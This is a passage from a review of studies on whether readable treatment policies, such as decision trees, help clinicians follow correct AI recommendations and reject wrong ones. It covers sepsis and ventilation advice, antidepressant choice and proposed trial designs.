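A doctor could rate the ventilator tree ten out of ten for clarity and correctly predict that it puts a patient with a carbon dioxide reading of 85 in the same group as one with a reading of 40. Whether the doctor then overrides the tree for the patient at 85 depends on medical knowledge, attention and time. How often doctors follow correct recommendations also means little unless we know how often they reject wrong ones, because a doctor who follows every recommendation will follow all the correct ones.

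### Ratings from ten clinicians

Tschernutter and colleagues sent a short questionnaire to eight doctors and two pharmacists in Germany, Sweden and Switzerland, asking them to rate the five-box HIV policy, a decision tree and a linear score from 0 ("black box") to 10 ("fully transparent"). Nine of the ten rated the boxes above 5, and nine said they would consider using recommendations in that form. On average they slightly preferred the tree, even though the researchers had described the boxes as "our 'new' artificial intelligence" and warned that the other two methods had no theoretical guarantee of accuracy.

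The questionnaire didn't ask anyone to rate a network, treat a patient or look for mistakes, yet the policy contains an oddity. For a 30-year-old who weighs 60 kg, with a CD8 count of 500 and a score of 90 out of 100 for everyday functioning, it recommends two drugs at a CD4 count of 411, one drug from 412 to 449, and two again at 450. This pattern is hard to explain medically and probably reflects where the edges of the boxes happened to fall in the trial data. Anyone can find it in the printed rules, but we don't know whether any of the nine who would consider using them noticed it.

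Clinicians can also give high ratings to a model that has learned very little. In the POETREE study, they rated an ordinary decision tree easiest to understand, although it predicted antibiotic prescriptions no better than guessing.

### Predicting what a rule will do

Silva and colleagues, who developed the differentiable trees described earlier, gave people a more demanding task. Participants looked at policies for balancing a pole on a simulated cart and worked out what each would do in a given situation. The tree and the rule list were significantly easier to interpret than the neural network (p < 0.001). This is direct evidence in favour of trees, but the task was not medical.

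The size of the model matters as well as its type. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, tested 1,000 people on models that researchers usually consider interpretable. Participants calculated a model's output for a given input and worked out how the output would change if the input changed slightly. They became less accurate as the calculation required more operations. The second task resembles a question doctors often face, such as whether the advice would change if the patient's blood pressure fell by ten points.

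A reader who gets one test in fifty wrong would reach the correct leaf 94% of the time in a tree of depth 3, but 83% of the time at depth 9, the limit that Matsson and colleagues set for their arthritis and sepsis trees. Ringer and Tokic point out, though, that people may find a large tree with clearer variables more readable than a small one, and they call for user studies to find out which measures of size match what people understand.

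Being able to predict what a tree will recommend is useful mainly because it lets a doctor anticipate the patients for whom the tree will go wrong. Doctors don't need this skill to apply a tree, since software can follow one without making mistakes.

### Explanations and agreement

The best evidence on how doctors respond to learned treatment policies comes from a study of the AI Clinician, which is neither a tree nor a deep network. *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) rebuilt it with newer records and tested its advice with 24 intensive-care clinicians, who thought aloud while deciding how to treat four sepsis patients. Each clinician treated one patient without advice, one with a plain recommendation, one with a chart of the five readings that mattered most, and one with a chart comparing five possible treatments.

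When the advice came with the chart of readings, clinicians rated it 0.83 points more useful on a seven-point scale and rated its effect on their confidence 1.08 points higher. But their choices matched the AI's about 42% of the time whether or not they saw an explanation, compared with 33% when they saw no advice. With only 24 decisions in each condition, even the difference between 33% and 42% could be due to chance. The conditions also came in a fixed order, so the higher ratings may partly reflect growing familiarity with the system.

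Agreement was bound to be fairly low, because Sivaraman and colleagues chose cases in which the AI disagreed with usual practice. The think-aloud recordings reveal more about how clinicians used the advice:

| Pattern | Clinicians |
|---|---|
| Ignored the advice in every case | 7 |
| Accepted some parts and rejected or delayed others | 12 |
| Accepted or rejected each recommendation as a whole | 3 |
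| Accepted at least part of every recommendation | 2 |

The most common pattern, which Sivaraman and colleagues call negotiation, causes a problem for both trees and networks because the estimated value of a policy assumes that doctors follow it in full. If a leaf recommends some fluid and a low dose of vasopressor, and the doctor gives the fluid but waits two hours before deciding on the vasopressor, the patient is receiving a treatment plan that nobody has evaluated.

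In *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (2023), Nagendran, Festor and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 86 intensive-care doctors. The doctors prescribed hourly doses for patients from the AI Clinician's records. For each patient, they saw no advice, the doses other doctors had given, the AI's dose, or the AI's dose with an explanation. The explanation listed the five readings that best matched the typical patient in the same group.

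When doctors saw the AI's dose, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 mL an hour from doses chosen without advice. When they also saw the explanation, the average difference was 85 mL an hour. For vasopressors, it was 0.05 µg/kg/min with or without the explanation, so the explanation made no visible difference to the doses. We can't tell whether the changes were improvements, because nobody knows the right dose for these patients.

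Doctors who rated the explanations as more useful didn't follow the explained advice more closely. This is a good reason to be cautious about studies that measure only ratings, including the questionnaire on the HIV policy.

### When the advice is wrong

To measure how often clinicians reject bad advice, researchers must know which advice is bad. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections*, Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues (2021) asked 220 American clinicians, most of them psychiatrists, to choose antidepressants for invented patients. Five specialists had already scored each drug for each patient as a poor choice (0), a fair one (0.5) or the best (1). Two-thirds of the recommendations the clinicians received were right, and one-third were wrong.

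Clinicians scored 0.357 on average without advice and 0.356 with it. Correct advice raised their score to 0.384, though not significantly, and wrong advice lowered it to 0.299. They would have scored 0.667 by always following the advice, so in this experiment they lost more by ignoring correct advice than by accepting wrong advice.

The next table shows how clinicians did when the advice was wrong. They rated their confidence and the usefulness of the advice from 1 to 5.

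| What clinicians saw | Score | Confidence | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | 0.357 | 3.67 | – |
| Wrong advice, no explanation | 0.298 | 3.60 | 3.38 |
| Wrong advice, with a note that it used diagnosis codes | 0.311 | 3.65 | 3.36 |
| Wrong advice, with the four most important facts about the patient | 0.262 | 3.67 | 3.48 |
| Wrong advice, with prescribing rules of thumb | 0.327 | 3.57 | 3.36 |

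Clinicians made their worst choices when shown the list of important facts, but were as confident as they had been without any advice. The list was the only kind of explanation that scored significantly below no advice. The differences between the kinds of explanation were not significant, so the list may not have been more harmful than the others.

The rules of thumb, such as preferring sedating drugs for patients with insomnia, are the closest thing here to a readable policy. Scores were 0.065 higher with them than with the list of facts, though the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.035. Even if the difference is real, it may not apply to trees. Experts wrote the rules of thumb separately from the advice, so a rule could contradict a bad recommendation, whereas a faulty tree shows the doctor the same tests that produced its bad recommendation.

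Jacobs and colleagues also found that clinicians who knew more about machine learning tended to rate the advice as more useful. Yet those who said they were extremely familiar with machine learning chose the recommended drug only 5% of the time, compared with 34% for those who weren't familiar with it at all.

Intensive-care doctors were better at spotting dangerous doses in *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025). In a simulated ward in London, 38 physicians each examined six mannequin patients with sepsis, prescribed fluid and a vasopressor, and then saw invented AI advice with four kinds of explanation. Two of the six recommendations were unsafe. The physicians said they would stop a machine from carrying out 83% of the unsafe recommendations and 29% of the safe ones.

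The 92% figure for unsafe advice in the paper's abstract includes physicians who asked for a senior opinion, but the 29% for safe advice doesn't, so the two aren't comparable. Using the 83%, physicians would have let about 13 of the 76 unsafe recommendations go ahead, some of them while asking for help, and stopped about 44 of the 152 safe ones. Stopping a safe recommendation may do no harm if the physician's own dose is just as good, but it removes any benefit the policy might have had.

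These results probably overstate how well doctors would catch a tree's mistakes. Festor and colleagues made the unsafe doses extreme, but a badly placed cut-off in a tree might produce a dose that looks ordinary and is wrong for the patient. The physicians also had to choose their own dose before seeing the advice, which gave them something to compare it with. A hospital could use that step with any kind of policy.

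Everyone in the experiment saw explanations, so it can't show whether the explanations helped. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2024) analysed where 19 of the same physicians looked. They looked at the AI screen far more often when the advice was unsafe, but almost all of the increase was for the recommendation itself. They fixated on the explanations an average of 94 times with unsafe advice and 75 times with safe advice, but 19 people are too few to tell whether that difference is real. They also didn't look back at the patient's chart or monitor more often when the advice was unsafe. They may have rejected unsafe doses because the numbers looked wrong, without working out why the AI had suggested them.

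### Would a tree do better than these explanations?

Supporters of trees can fairly object that none of these explanations was a readable policy. A list of important readings doesn't show what the policy would have done if a reading had been different. In the AI Clinician experiment, one clinician wondered why a low blood urea nitrogen, a measure of kidney function, should lead to fluids rather than vasopressors. The chart didn't show why, because it covered only how the system had sorted the patient into a group. A tree would have shown the cut-off and the treatment on each side of it.

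A tree also shows which information it leaves out. Eleven of the 24 clinicians in that experiment wanted to gather more evidence at the bedside, for example by ultrasound or by raising the patient's legs to see whether more fluid would help. A doctor who can see that a tree ignores such tests has good reason to override it when one of them gives a clear result. With a network, the doctor would need a list of its inputs to know what it ignores, and still couldn't tell how much each input mattered.

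The evidence that readability can backfire comes from outside medicine. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) treats interpretability as something researchers can study only indirectly, by varying the number of features in a model and whether people see its workings, then measuring whether people can predict its output, follow it and detect its errors. In its experiments, people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. Those who saw the workings of a model with few features could predict its output better, but they didn't follow it more closely. People who saw a model's workings were also worse at noticing and correcting its large mistakes, apparently because they had too much information.

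Clinicians know far more about their patients than those participants knew about apartments, so they may be better at finding faults in a visible rule. But expertise also makes it easier to invent a justification for a rule, as Lee and colleagues may have done for the blood pressure test in their ventilator tree. A tired doctor could do the same for a path that leads to the wrong dose.

The case for readability is therefore stronger before a policy is put into use than at the bedside. Specialists with an afternoon to review a tree can look for odd cut-offs, as Lee and colleagues did, and refuse to use the tree until someone has dealt with them. Reading the tree may well lower their trust in it, as it should if the tree is bad. At the bedside, a doctor has minutes and sees one path at a time, and we have no good evidence that seeing the path improves the decision.

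Clinicians may not use a rule even when it is easy to read. In the hospital that de Nadal audited, no more than about half of the patients who reached the norepinephrine threshold received vasopressin as the rule required. The rule had only one test, so difficulty understanding it can't explain why doctors didn't follow it, though some may have had good reasons.

### Evidence from trials

Clinicians say they care more about proof that a policy works. In Nagendran and colleagues' prescribing experiment, 86 doctors rated how important types of evidence were in deciding whether to use an AI system. They gave randomised trials 3.33 out of 5 and observational evidence 3.01. The gap is modest, and it comes from the same kind of self-report that failed to predict their prescribing. Several of the clinicians Sivaraman and colleagues interviewed said their trust would depend on the published evidence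 and methods, which they would read before using the system. One of them would then either adopt it or "shoot holes in it".

A trial can show that patients do better on average when doctors have access to a policy, which reading the policy can't establish. If the policy works badly for only a few patients, a trial can't show which ones, but a tree might make them easier to find. A hospital should prefer a network that has reduced deaths in a good trial to a tree that clinicians merely like. No such network for sepsis or ventilation appears in the evidence so far, so hospitals would be choosing between policies without that proof.

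Sivaraman and colleagues describe a circular problem in which clinicians won't follow a policy until a trial supports it, but a trial can't show much unless clinicians follow the policy. A readable tree would be useful if it made doctors more willing to take part in a trial, even if it never improved a decision, but none of these studies measured whether it has that effect.

An experiment could test fairly cheaply whether readability affects decisions. Researchers would choose patients for whom a tree and a network recommend the same treatment, so that only the presentation differs, and randomly assign clinicians to see the recommendation with the tree or as the network's output. Some recommendations would be wrong in ways that matter but aren't obvious, and the main results would be how often clinicians followed the right ones and rejected the wrong ones. Each group would need to judge about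 160 wrong recommendations to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in rejections from 83% to 93%, even if every judgement were independent. The 38 physicians in Festor and colleagues' study judged 76 wrong recommendations in total.
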